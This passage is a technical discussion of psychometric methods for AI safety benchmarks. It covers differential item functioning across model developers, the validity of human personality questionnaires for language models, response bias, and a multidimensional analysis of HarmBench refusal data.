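With 20 models per developer, a rating of "negligible" therefore means only that the analyst has not ruled out chance. A safety team that read it as "harmless" would keep an item that may strongly favour one developer. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that ETS's rule for the top category often misses DIF even with large samples.

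Small groups also make false alarms look serious. If A had passed 7 times in the low band and B twice, the item would just have reached significance (p = 0.04), with an odds ratio of 6.4. Almost any item that reaches significance in groups this small will look extreme, even if the real difference is slight or absent. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues, about 5% of the items without DIF were flagged in samples of up to 200, and most of those appeared to have large DIF. False alarms were more frequent in samples of 10,000, reaching 44% in one condition, but all were negligible in size.

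Maeda and Lu say that each group usually needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the refusal benchmark HarmBench, included 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, the only two named developers with enough models for a stable comparison.

Mantel–Haenszel is a good choice for detecting uniform DIF. In simulations in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014), it had more power to detect uniform DIF than a likelihood-ratio test from item response theory. But it can miss non-uniform DIF altogether. If half of each family were at θ = −1 and half at θ = 1, the ambiguous shutdown item would give odds ratios of about 0.4 and 2.5 in the two bands, and a common odds ratio of exactly 1. To address this, *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*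 (Penfield, 2003) adds a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls from band to band, and the combination performed well in simulations.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression handles both kinds of DIF in one model and does not need bands. For each item, the analyst fits

log odds of passing = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG,

where S is the total score and G is 0 for A's models and 1 for B's. The group term β₂ shifts B's curve, and the interaction term β₃ changes its steepness.

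The analyst fits the model with S alone, then adds G, then adds SG. If adding G improves the fit by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding SG improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. For item 20 of Briggs's mathematics test, adding the group term reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, by 18.5 (p < 0.001), while adding the interaction reduced it by only 0.002 (p = 0.96). The item was harder for female students than for male students with the same total score, and the odds ratio between the two groups was about the same at every total score.

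The method can also include several characteristics at once, including continuous ones. For example, it could test whether an honesty item depends on a model's release date as well as its developer, which matters if one developer's models in the sample are mostly older.

Regression has its own measures of effect size, which can give different results from delta. Cichrová and colleagues analysed health complaints reported by 180,553 adolescents. At an average total score, 15-year-olds had nearly an 83% chance of reporting trouble sleeping, and 11-year-olds had a 70% chance. Under the older cut-offs, that item's DIF was large by delta, moderate by the average difference in probability, and negligible by the gain in explained variation. The researchers propose new cut-offs to make the measures agree more closely, but the item still ranged from negligible to large under them. A report of "no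 large DIF" in a safety benchmark should therefore name the measure and its cut-offs.

### Tests on item parameters

Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression usually match models on observed scores. Other methods estimate θ together with each item's difficulty and discrimination, then test whether the item parameters differ between families.

Lord's chi-square estimates an item's parameters separately for each family, places them on a common scale, and divides the squared difference by its sampling variance. For difficulty alone this is

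(b_B − b_A)² / (SE_A² + SE_B²),

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. If an accounts item has estimated difficulties of 0 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.3, the result is 0.64 / 0.18 = 3.6, just short of the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. The full version tests difficulty and discrimination together and allows for the correlation between their estimates.

The likelihood-ratio test compares two fits to the whole response matrix. The first gives every item the same parameters in both families but lets the families differ in the average and spread of θ. The second also lets the parameters of only the studied item differ between families. The test has two degrees of freedom, one for difficulty and one for discrimination. The analyst repeats it for every item. Cole and Lacey point out that if any other item has DIF, the baseline statistical model is already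 wrong, which can bias the test.

In the studies Cole and Lacey review, the test performed fairly well with about 300 test-takers in each of two equal groups. They recommend correcting for the number of tests. On a 500-item benchmark with no DIF, testing each item at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms.

### Regularised methods for many families

With ten model families and 200 items, there are 1,800 possible differences in difficulty from a reference family, before one considers discrimination. Testing them one at a time is laborious, and the result can depend on the order of the tests. Regularised methods estimate all the differences together and charge a price for each:

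penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood − w × Σ|δ|.

Each δ is the difference between one family's parameter for an item and the reference family's, and w sets how heavily these differences are penalised. The analyst chooses the values that maximise the whole expression. A difference that improves the fit by less than its penalty becomes exactly zero, so the method selects the items with DIF and the anchors in a single step. Wallin and Huang also describe a version that penalises all of an item's differences together, so that the item is either invariant in every family or free to vary in all of them.

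Cole and Lacey cite evidence that a total sample of 500 can be enough if the DIF is large and confined to a few items. Regularisation produced fewer false alarms than ordinary model comparisons did when many items had DIF.

The penalty helps determine how much of a gap between families is DIF and how much is impact. When all discriminations are equal, placing the families so that the median item has no DIF minimises the sum of absolute differences. In the honesty test with five accounts items, the median item is an ordinary one, so the method gives the right answer. If eleven of the 20 items were harder for B by 0.8, the median would be one of those. Treating the eleven as fair and the other nine as favouring B gives a sum of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, while the truth gives 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the method would choose the first explanation. B would then look less honest, and nine fair items would look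 biased in its favour. Ordinary confidence intervals don't reveal this error, and Wallin and Huang add that they are generally too optimistic because the same data selected the anchors.

All these procedures require someone to choose the groups, and grouping models by developer may be the wrong choice. Wallin and Huang describe tree-based methods that search recorded characteristics to find groups for which a question works differently. For language models, those characteristics might be size or release date. Mixture models instead infer hidden groups from the responses, but they need more data and may find groups that correspond to nothing recognisable.

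### Why matching is circular

A fair test of an item compares models that are equally honest. The usual measure of honesty is the total score, which includes the item being tested and every other item that might have differential item functioning (DIF).

This would be harmless if no item had DIF and all items were equally discriminating. When items differ in discrimination and one family is more honest on average, models with the same total score can differ in expected θ, and a fair item may appear to have DIF. A related procedure, SIBTEST, adjusts each family's scores for this difference and, according to Cole and Lacey, flags fewer fair items. The problem is often small in large samples. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* found that matching on observed scores and matching on true ability gave similar odds ratios, even when the groups had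 quite different ability distributions.

DIF in the matching score itself is more serious. In the 20-item test, a model from B that passes ten items must be slightly more honest than a model from A that passes ten, because five of the items are harder for B's models. An analyst who matches the two models on their totals treats them as equally honest. B's extra honesty makes the ordinary items look easier for B than they are, and hides part of B's disadvantage on the accounts items.

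The next table shows how this distortion grows with the number of items that are harder for B by 0.8. The true delta is −1.88 on those items, which is large, and 0 on the others. The figures apply to models that pass ten of the 20 items and leave out chance variation.

| Items harder for B | B's hidden lead in θ at equal totals | Apparent delta, harder items | Apparent delta, other items |
|---|---|---|---|
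| 5 | 0.2 | −1.42 | +0.46 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.94 | +0.94 |
| 15 | 0.6 | −0.46 | +1.42 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0 | (none left) |

With five biased items, the analysis finds the right ones but rates their DIF as moderate. With ten, half the test is strongly biased against B, yet the analysis rates every item's DIF as negligible. With fifteen, only the five fair items reach the moderate category, and they now seem to favour B. When all 20 items are harder for B by the same amount, the analysis detects no DIF.

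Leaving the studied item out of the score does not solve this, since the remaining items may also have DIF.

### Purification and anchors

The standard remedy is purification. The analyst removes the flagged items from the matching score, matches the models again on the remaining items, retests every item, and repeats these steps until the list of flagged items stops changing.

If the analyst flags items with at least moderate DIF, purification works when five items are biased. It removes those five, matches on the fifteen fair items, and finds the true deltas of −1.88 and 0. With ten biased items, it removes nothing because no item crosses the threshold. With fifteen, it removes the five fair items and matches on the biased ones. The biased items then appear unbiased, while the fair items appear to favour B with a delta of +1.88. The list of flagged items has stopped changing, but it is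 wrong. Wallin and Huang therefore warn that convergence alone does not show that the remaining items are invariant.

Zwick's review found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favours one group, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. Balanced DIF largely cancels out in the total, so the total is already a reasonably good match, and removing items can disturb the balance. Zwick recommends purification for analysts who know nothing about the likely pattern. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also reject the common assumption that purification always makes the results more accurate.

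The alternative is to choose the anchor items in advance, but an item chosen as an anchor may not be invariant. Wallin and Huang illustrate the risk with five items whose true DIF, in log odds, is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in favour of one group. An analyst who uses only the last item as an anchor will estimate the DIF as −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and will overestimate that group's average trait by 0.8. The three fair items then appear biased against the group and the most biased item appears fair, yet these estimates fit the responses as well as the true values do.

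A biased anchor can be easier to detect when there are several, because anchors with different amounts of DIF cannot all fit at once and the conflict may show up as misfit. More anchors also link the families' scales more precisely, but each added anchor could itself be biased. For a safety benchmark, reasonable candidates would be items written after both developers had finished training, with outcomes that need no interpretation, such as whether a process stopped when an operator ordered it to. Even those could favour one family, for example if its models are more used to the software involved.

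Some conclusions hold whichever anchors the analyst chooses. If all items discriminate equally, the difference in difficulty between two items does not depend on where the analyst places the families on the scale. The analyst can therefore establish that accounts items are harder, relative to sales items, for B than for A, but cannot tell from this comparison whether the accounts items are too hard for B or the sales items too easy.

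These comparisons cannot detect a bias that makes every item harder for one family by the same amount, because the relative difficulties still match and a lower θ for the whole family would explain the responses just as well. Briggs notes that DIF analysis assumes at least some items are unbiased. If a judge marked B down equally on every item because of its writing style, we could not detect this from the response matrix, however many models and items it contained. We would need other evidence, such as scores from people who did not know which model had written each answer.

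### What a flag means

A flag means that models from different families passed an item at different rates despite having the same matching score. It is a reason to read the item, because the statistics alone cannot show whether the item is unfair.

A flagged item often measures something besides the main trait, and the analyst has to decide whether that something is part of the construct. Skill at reading accounts is not part of honesty, so DIF caused by that skill is bias. But suppose the flagged items test whether models admit their own mistakes, and B does worse on them than on items about other people's products. Most definitions of honesty include admitting mistakes, so the flag would show that the two families are honest in different ways, and deleting the items would hide a real weakness in B.

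In school tests, DIF may often come from content that the test is meant to cover. Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics items, then identified the words that drove its predictions. Test writers had already screened the items for fairness, and only about 6% showed moderate or larger DIF between male and female students. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test plan deliberately included. Maeda and Lu suggest that this may explain why experts who review flagged items often find no clear explanation for the DIF. Their evidence is correlational, and wording explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared. It is still a good reason not to delete flagged safety items automatically, although it does not show that such items are usually legitimate.

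The way the data are analysed can also cause a question to be flagged. Wallin and Huang cite work on an international school test in which some of the DIF between countries disappeared once the researchers allowed asymmetric item curves. Translation is another possible cause. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant DIF relative to English in nearly half the items of a multilingual mathematics benchmark.

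Once the cause is reasonably clear, the tester can rewrite the item, remove it, or keep it with separate parameters for each family. Removing it narrows what the test covers. With separate parameters, the item still helps to compare models within a family, but it no longer helps to show which family is more honest. It helps to add up the items' effects on the total score before choosing, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. The totals may then be comparable, but scores on the accounts items alone would still be misleading for choosing a model for financial work.

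## Do methods built for people work on language models?

Procedures for finding DIF compare groups of test-takers, and most need hundreds in each group. In a school exam, the test-takers are pupils who each sit the exam once and come from a population such as the fifteen-year-olds of one country. With language models, it is not obvious what counts as a test-taker or a population. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual that answers a little differently each time, or a population from which every prompt draws a new individual. Researchers have used both interpretations. In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues warn against choosing between them ad hoc, because calibrating a test requires a well-defined population.

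### Who are the test-takers?

There are at least five candidates, and invariance means something different under each.

| Test-taker | Groups | What invariance of an honesty item would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Model families | Equally honest models from A and B have the same chance of passing |
| A single run of a model | Models | Equally honest runs of A and B have the same chance of passing |
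| A model playing a persona | Models | Equally honest characters have the same chance of passing, whichever model plays them |
| A checkpoint | Stages of training | The item is as hard late in training as early on, at equal honesty |
| A model under one prompt configuration | Configurations | The format does not change how the item relates to honesty |

Grouping whole models by developer comes closest to showing what leaderboard readers want to know. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, count each model as one respondent, and they count different sizes from the same family separately because each is a distinct trained system. The population that such models represent is less clear. A developer's range might include a flagship, a cheap version and last year's versions of both. A finding about those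 four extends to the developer's next model only if that model resembles them.

Repeated runs of one model easily provide a large sample, but they are almost useless for factor analysis. Suppose a tester runs one model 500 times and presents each item in a new conversation. The same weights produce every answer independently, so knowing that a run passed one item does not help predict whether it passed another. Across runs, the correlations between items are zero apart from chance, and so are the loadings, even if the model is extremely honest. Factor analysis can detect a trait only when test-takers differ in it, and runs of one model do not differ in it.

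In practice, a model's answers may hardly vary between runs. Sühr and colleagues (2023) tried plain repeated runs and found too little variance for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures, which make answers more random. Presenting all the items in one conversation can create correlations, but these may arise because the model keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

Testers can supply the missing variance by telling the model to answer as different characters, such as someone who loves hiking or a cautious accountant, and treating each character as a test-taker. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a 2023 study that supports such testing, resampled models' answers 1,250 times across combinations of biographical descriptions and item instructions. Any factor found this way describes how the model's answers change across personas. An honesty test could be invariant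 across personas in two models and still not show which model is more honest without a persona. If businesses will deploy the model under their own instructions, however, those instructions are the right population to sample.

Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing early with late checkpoints resembles testing the same children every year. If the training data start to include scenarios much like the test items, the items become easier without any change in honesty, and a test of invariance across checkpoints might detect this. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred separately trained models. Outsiders can also rarely obtain checkpoints of commercial systems.

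When the groups being compared are prompt configurations, such as multiple choice and free text, the same models can appear in every group, an advantage that studies comparing men and women don't have. The tester must still decide whether the format changed the measurement or the behaviour, since a model might really be more honest in conversation than when filling in a form.

None of this can test invariance between two single models that each took the test once. Their response matrix has two rows, so neither group has any variation from which to estimate a loading. Meredith's condition also compares groups at equal θ, and the tester is trying to find out whether the two models have equal θ. A single model can serve as a group only if it supplies many test-takers, such as personas.

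A tester can run a weaker check if the items have already been calibrated on other models. Suppose that calibration gave a = 1 and b = 0 for all 20 items of the honesty test, and the tester then runs model B 100 times. B passes 50% of the time on the fifteen ordinary items and 31% on the five accounts items, or 45.25% overall. Under the calibration, a model with that total should also pass 45.25% of the time on the accounts items. B falls short by 14 points, which is more than six standard errors, so its pattern of answers is unusual. The tester can't tell from this check why the pattern is unusual, and the result depends on the calibration being accurate.

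### Few models and thousands of items

Psychological tests usually have many more test-takers than items. In the human data that Meyer and colleagues use, 20,993 people answered a 300-item personality inventory, or about 70 people per item. AI benchmarks tend to have many more items than models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a study in which 192 models, a large number for the field, answered more than 5,000 safety questions, or about 26 questions per model. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 benchmarks with a total of 41,871 items, for which the two-parameter logistic model would need 83,742 item parameters.

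Having far more items than models rules out the usual form of confirmatory factor analysis, whose standard estimator has to invert the table of covariances between items. With 192 models, the table for 5,000 items has a rank of at most 191, so it has no inverse. Analysts can combine items into subscores or use many more models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *AI Cartography*, applying confirmatory factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models.

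Item response theory can produce estimates from a wide, short matrix, but the estimates for single items are poor. If N models answer an item once and a = 1, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 2/√N, even if the analyst knows every model's θ. The audit of HarmBench had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. For two families of those sizes, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is at least 0.74. The accounts items differ by 0.8, so most tests on samples of that size would miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level requires about 100 models per family.

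More items would not help, because each one adds another difficulty parameter to estimate. More runs would help only up to a point, since the estimate for a family would still be based on 11 models.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the estimates hold up under such conditions. They took item parameters and distributions of capability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices from three common item response models. In a simulation the true values are known, so the researchers could check what each estimation tool recovered. They compared four tools that recent benchmark studies have used:

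- marginal maximum likelihood, the conventional method, which averages over an assumed distribution of θ
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural estimator with parallel networks for models and items

In tests across 18,000 conditions, the classical tools could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. An analyst with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have no tool that is both feasible and reliable.

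Published work already relies on the faster tools. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used variational inference to fit the simplest item response model, in which all items have the same discrimination, to each of 53 response matrices. Zhou and colleagues introduced a neural estimator of the kind that Jiang and colleagues tested, which they describe as accurate and reliable, and used it to build smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preferences. That result is compatible with the simulations, because a well-chosen subset of items can rank models sensibly even if many of the item parameters used to choose it are imprecise. Errors in hundreds of items partly cancel out in a total score, but they do not cancel out in a claim that one particular item favours developer A.

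The simulations may even be too optimistic. Jiang and colleagues generated their data from item response models, so the simulated items follow the formula and satisfy local independence, but real items may not. A tester can run the same kind of check on a safety benchmark by simulating data with the actual number of models and items and measuring how often the chosen tool recovers the order used to generate the data.

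### Clustered traits and saturated items

Marginal maximum likelihood usually assumes that θ is normally distributed. Language models often cluster instead, for example when a developer sells several versions each of a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one.

Suppose half of A's models have θ = −2 and half have θ = 2, and an item has a = 1 and b = 1. The models pass it 39% of the time on average. An analyst who assumes a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, and fixes the discrimination at 1, will estimate the difficulty at about 0.74. If B's models are normally distributed, the same analysis gives the correct value of 1 for B. The item then seems 0.26 harder for B, although it works identically in both families. An item with b = 0 would show no gap, so the error looks like DIF on particular items.

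Newer methods estimate the shape of the distribution along with the model's other parameters. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) does this with neural networks and tests the approach on distributions with several peaks or heavy tails. But each of its simulated samples has 2,000 respondents, many times the number of models any AI developer could supply.

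Saturated items are a simpler problem. If every model passes an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difficulty falls, so there is no finite best estimate. A Bayesian analysis still returns a number, but the prior largely determines it. Suppose a blatantly harmful prompt has a difficulty of −4 for A's models and −3 for B's, and all the models have θ = 0. A's models refuse 98% of the time and B's 95%. If each family has 20 models that answer once, there is about a 26% chance that all 40 refuse and the results show no difference between the families, although B's models comply more than twice as often. Running each model many times would help here because the failures are rare.

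### Models with common ancestors

Standard errors in all these methods assume independent test-takers. According to Sühr and colleagues' position paper, the Open LLM Leaderboard has about 4,500 models, many of which descend from very few pre-trained models. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are not independent, because they inherit its gaps in knowledge and its habits of phrasing.

Survey statisticians have a formula for what such clustering costs. If n test-takers come in clusters of m, and the results within a cluster correlate at ρ, an average over all of them is about as precise as one from

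n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent test-takers. Suppose 4,500 models come from 45 base models, with 100 descendants each. With ρ = 0.1 they are worth about 413 independent models, and with ρ = 0.5 about 89. An analysis that counts all 4,500 as independent would flag many items by chance. Keeping only one model per base model avoids this, as does computing the uncertainty by resampling whole lineages.

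Models from different developers can also share ancestry. If B trains on text written by A's models, B's models may pick up their quirks. An item that wrongly favours both families would then show no DIF between them, but would still put a third developer's models at a disadvantage. Statistical corrections for clustering do not fix this, because the groups themselves have become mixed.

The population of language models also changes quickly. Developers replace their models within months, and benchmark questions leak into training data, so items calibrated on last year's models may be easier or harder for this year's. Sühr and colleagues suggest that AI may need measurement frameworks that remain valid without a fixed population.

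They also point out that testers can intervene on models in ways that are impossible with people. A tester can change the order of the answer options and put the question to the same model again, with no memory of the first attempt. A developer can train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practised reading accounts. If the practised copy does better on the accounts items of an honesty test and no better on the others, reading skill is a likely cause of the DIF. No analysis of the two models' ordinary scores could show this. Two models are enough for a first result, but the developer would need to repeat the training a few times to rule out luck.

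### Human questionnaires given to models

Researchers have already tried giving complete human tests to language models, and personality inventories are the most studied of these. The usual ones measure the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They mix forward items, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, with reversed items, where agreeing indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one.

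Sühr and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers gave the models a 50-item inventory that more than a million people had completed online. They scored every answer from 1 to 5, flipped the reversed items so that a high score always meant more of the trait, and subtracted the average on reversed items from the average on forward items. A respondent who agreed strongly with everything would score 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which is rare among people (p < 0.005).

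The researchers then gave the models a 60-item inventory, using personas or a preset first answer to make their responses vary. In human data, the items separate into five blocks, one for each trait, with forward and reversed items loading in opposite directions. No model reproduced the five blocks in any setting, and only GPT-4 partly separated forward from reversed items. Configural invariance between people and models had failed, so there was no basis for comparing their averages. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three models on two other validated questionnaires and also found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar constructs in models.

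Similar averages would not have made the comparison valid. Sühr and colleagues point out in their position paper that human averages on these scales lie near the midpoint. A model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the midpoint once its answers to the reversed items are flipped.

That paper's numerical example is less convincing because it compares people with runs of a single model. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on openness of 0.60 in 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Openness therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. But a model with a perfectly stable personality would have the same openness in every run, so openness could explain none of the variation between runs. The low loading shows that the item cannot be used to compare runs, but not whether it could be used to compare models.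 Sühr and colleagues themselves say that treating a model as a population is disputable.

### What Meyer and colleagues found in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating models as the respondents. They tested 46 open models and ten proprietary ones, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and described each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + r + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, and ε is noise. A higher trait level θ raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reversed ones, while a higher response bias r raises both. The next table shows the calculation for two models, D and E, that have the same moderate neuroticism (θ = 3 on a scale from 1 to 5) but opposite biases.

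| | Model D (r = 1) | Model E (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to "I worry about things" | 4 | 2 |
| Answer to "I keep my cool" | 4 | 2 |
| Neuroticism, using only the forward item | 4 | 2 |
| Neuroticism, using only the reversed item (flipped) | 2 | 4 |
| Neuroticism, using both | 3 | 3 |

A tester can make either model look like the more neurotic one by choosing the items.

The correlation ρ between respondents' averages on forward items and their averages on reversed items is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in response bias. Under the formula above, and ignoring noise, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

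For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five models each answered every item with the same number. Excluding them lowered the models' correlations, but all remained positive.

These percentages describe differences between models, and bias can account for a large share of those differences either because the biases vary a lot or because the traits vary little. If post-training gave every model nearly the same personality, bias would account for most of the remaining variation even if each model's personality were real and stable. The result is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by such inventories, but weaker evidence that models have no dispositions, a conclusion Meyer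 and colleagues also caution against.

The bias is smaller in more capable models. The ten proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the open models (1 to 70 billion parameters), bias declined only weakly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant. The researchers tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, so newer models may well do better. Ten models are also too few to support much statistical inference.

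The bias resembles acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with an assertion whatever its content, in only some models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in people. All three models in the 2023 study leaned towards agreement, but some of the 56 models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. A standard correction for agreement would make the models that favour the low end look even further from the truth.

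### Why agreement between items can mislead

Researchers usually take agreement among a scale's items as evidence that the scale works. Meyer and colleagues compared this agreement across 29 instruments, including questionnaires about risk-taking and tasks in which the respondent chooses between lotteries. Where all or nearly all items pointed in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which testers would normally consider excellent. On balanced instruments, where about half the items are reversed, agreement fell to about zero, and alpha was −0.52 on one behavioural task. The correlation between an instrument's proportion of reversed items and the average correlation between its items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The pattern held under all ten prompting methods the researchers tried, and they ruled out difficulty with negated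 sentences as the explanation.

The same thing could happen in a safety test, although Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk. A refusal test made up entirely of harmful prompts resembles a questionnaire with no reversed items. A model that refuses almost everything passes, and its results are highly consistent across prompts. Harmless prompts can serve as reversed items, because a general tendency to refuse raises the score on harmful prompts but lowers it on harmless ones. A corrigibility questionnaire in which the corrigible answer is always "yes" cannot distinguish corrigibility from a preference for saying yes.

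A test of invariance between model families might not catch the problem. If every item is forward, a higher average r in B's models looks like a higher θ, as any shift common to all items does. If some items are reversed and their scores are flipped, the bias raises scores on the forward items and lowers them on the reversed ones, so no single value of θ can account for both. An invariance test on such answers therefore means little unless some items are reversed.

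Even a balanced scale has to predict behaviour. Sühr and colleagues' position paper cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The models' scores did not track their behaviour in practical tasks. So a company that chose the model with the lowest sexism score could not assume that the model would write the least sexist text.

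### The case for keeping the questionnaires

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* reported reliable and valid personality scores for some models under specific prompts. Meyer and colleagues reply that all such reliability figures should be re-examined, because a response bias makes unbalanced scales appear reliable. The persona method also measures how well a model plays characters, which matters if the product is a character but is weak evidence of the model's default behaviour.

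A stronger argument is that the failures may come from the rating scale. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that models' answers to human questionnaires often lack the expected structure, but it describes two alternatives that did better. One group of researchers inferred values from models' free writing and largely recovered the circular arrangement in Schwartz's psychological theory of values, which places compatible values next to each other. Another group added detailed scenarios with behavioural choices and found sensible relations between traits, including a strong negative one between agreeableness and "dark" traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

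Switching from self-reports to choices is not enough to avoid bias, since the lottery tasks were at least as vulnerable to it as the questionnaires. Free text offers no scale or labelled option to favour, but someone then has to classify the text, and if a language model does so, its errors become part of the score. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of the items. This would take less work, but nobody has tested it yet, and reversing the scale on all of the items did not help.

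Researchers can also keep the method but drop the human traits. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looks for the dimensions that emerge when diverse models answer human questionnaires, without presupposing the human ones. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes banks of calibrated items for dispositions that matter in a language model. One kind of item would test whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure, and another whether it can describe its limitations without inventing abilities. Such items suit language models better than "I like to go to parties" does, but calibrating them, as with any item bank, requires many independent models.

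Developers can also use existing inventories as diagnostics without assuming that models have the traits. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias was stable in direction and size, especially within a single inventory. A developer could therefore give the same balanced questionnaire to each new version of a model and investigate if the bias changes suddenly. The developer could also check whether the model favours one end of a scale before relying on its answers to a safety questionnaire. The bias carried over less well between self-reports and tasks, so this check should use the same answer format as the safety test.

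## Do safety benchmarks measure one property across developers?

Most safety benchmarks record how a model handles requests instead of asking it to describe itself, which avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. But comparing models by their total scores still assumes that one trait accounts for the results. If a refusal test measures two traits, and developers have trained for them to different degrees, a gap between two models' totals could reflect a difference in either trait or both.

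Uneven results alone do not show that a test measures several traits. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, complied with 44% of harmful requests overall, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. A single refusal trait could produce this pattern if surveillance requests are much harder to refuse. In the two-parameter logistic model with discrimination a = 1, their difficulty would have to be about five units higher than that of trafficking requests. A change in the models' ranking between topics would be better evidence of a second trait, for example if one model refused more trafficking requests than another but fewer surveillance requests.

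### Several traits in one formula

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model a position on two or more traits. With two traits, the chance of passing an item is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d).

The item has a separate discrimination for each trait, and d sets its overall difficulty. If a₂ = 0, the model reduces to the two-parameter logistic model. If both discriminations are positive, a high position on one trait can make up for a low position on the other.

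Suppose θ₁ is a tendency to refuse dangerous requests and θ₂ is a tendency not to reproduce copyrighted text. Model G has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, and model H has θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1. Weapons items depend only on θ₁ and song-lyrics items only on θ₂, all with a discrimination of 1 and d = 0. G passes 73% of the weapons items and 27% of the lyrics items, and H does the opposite. They tie at 50% on a test with equal numbers of both, but a different mix would put one of them ahead, as with the sales and accounting scenarios.

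An exploratory analysis allows every item to depend on every trait and estimates the strength of each relationship from the data. A confirmatory analysis requires far fewer parameters because the analyst decides in advance which items belong to which trait. This is an important advantage when the sample contains few AI models.

### One refusal trait does not explain HarmBench

Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard averages scores from five benchmarks, four of which contain prompts that a safe model should refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results. They used version 1.17.0, which covered 81 models. On three of the four benchmarks, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

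Two language models had judged every answer, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave the top rating. That left 398 usable items of three types:

- 199 standard items, which make a harmful request directly
- 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario
- 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text

The researchers hid a fifth of the cells in the response matrix, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions. Predicting a 67% chance of passing in every cell would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

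The last column of the next table converts each log-loss back into a typical (geometric mean) probability.

| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter logistic | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Equal discriminations | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter logistic plus a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
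| Confirmatory, by item type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Confirmatory, by subject of the harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

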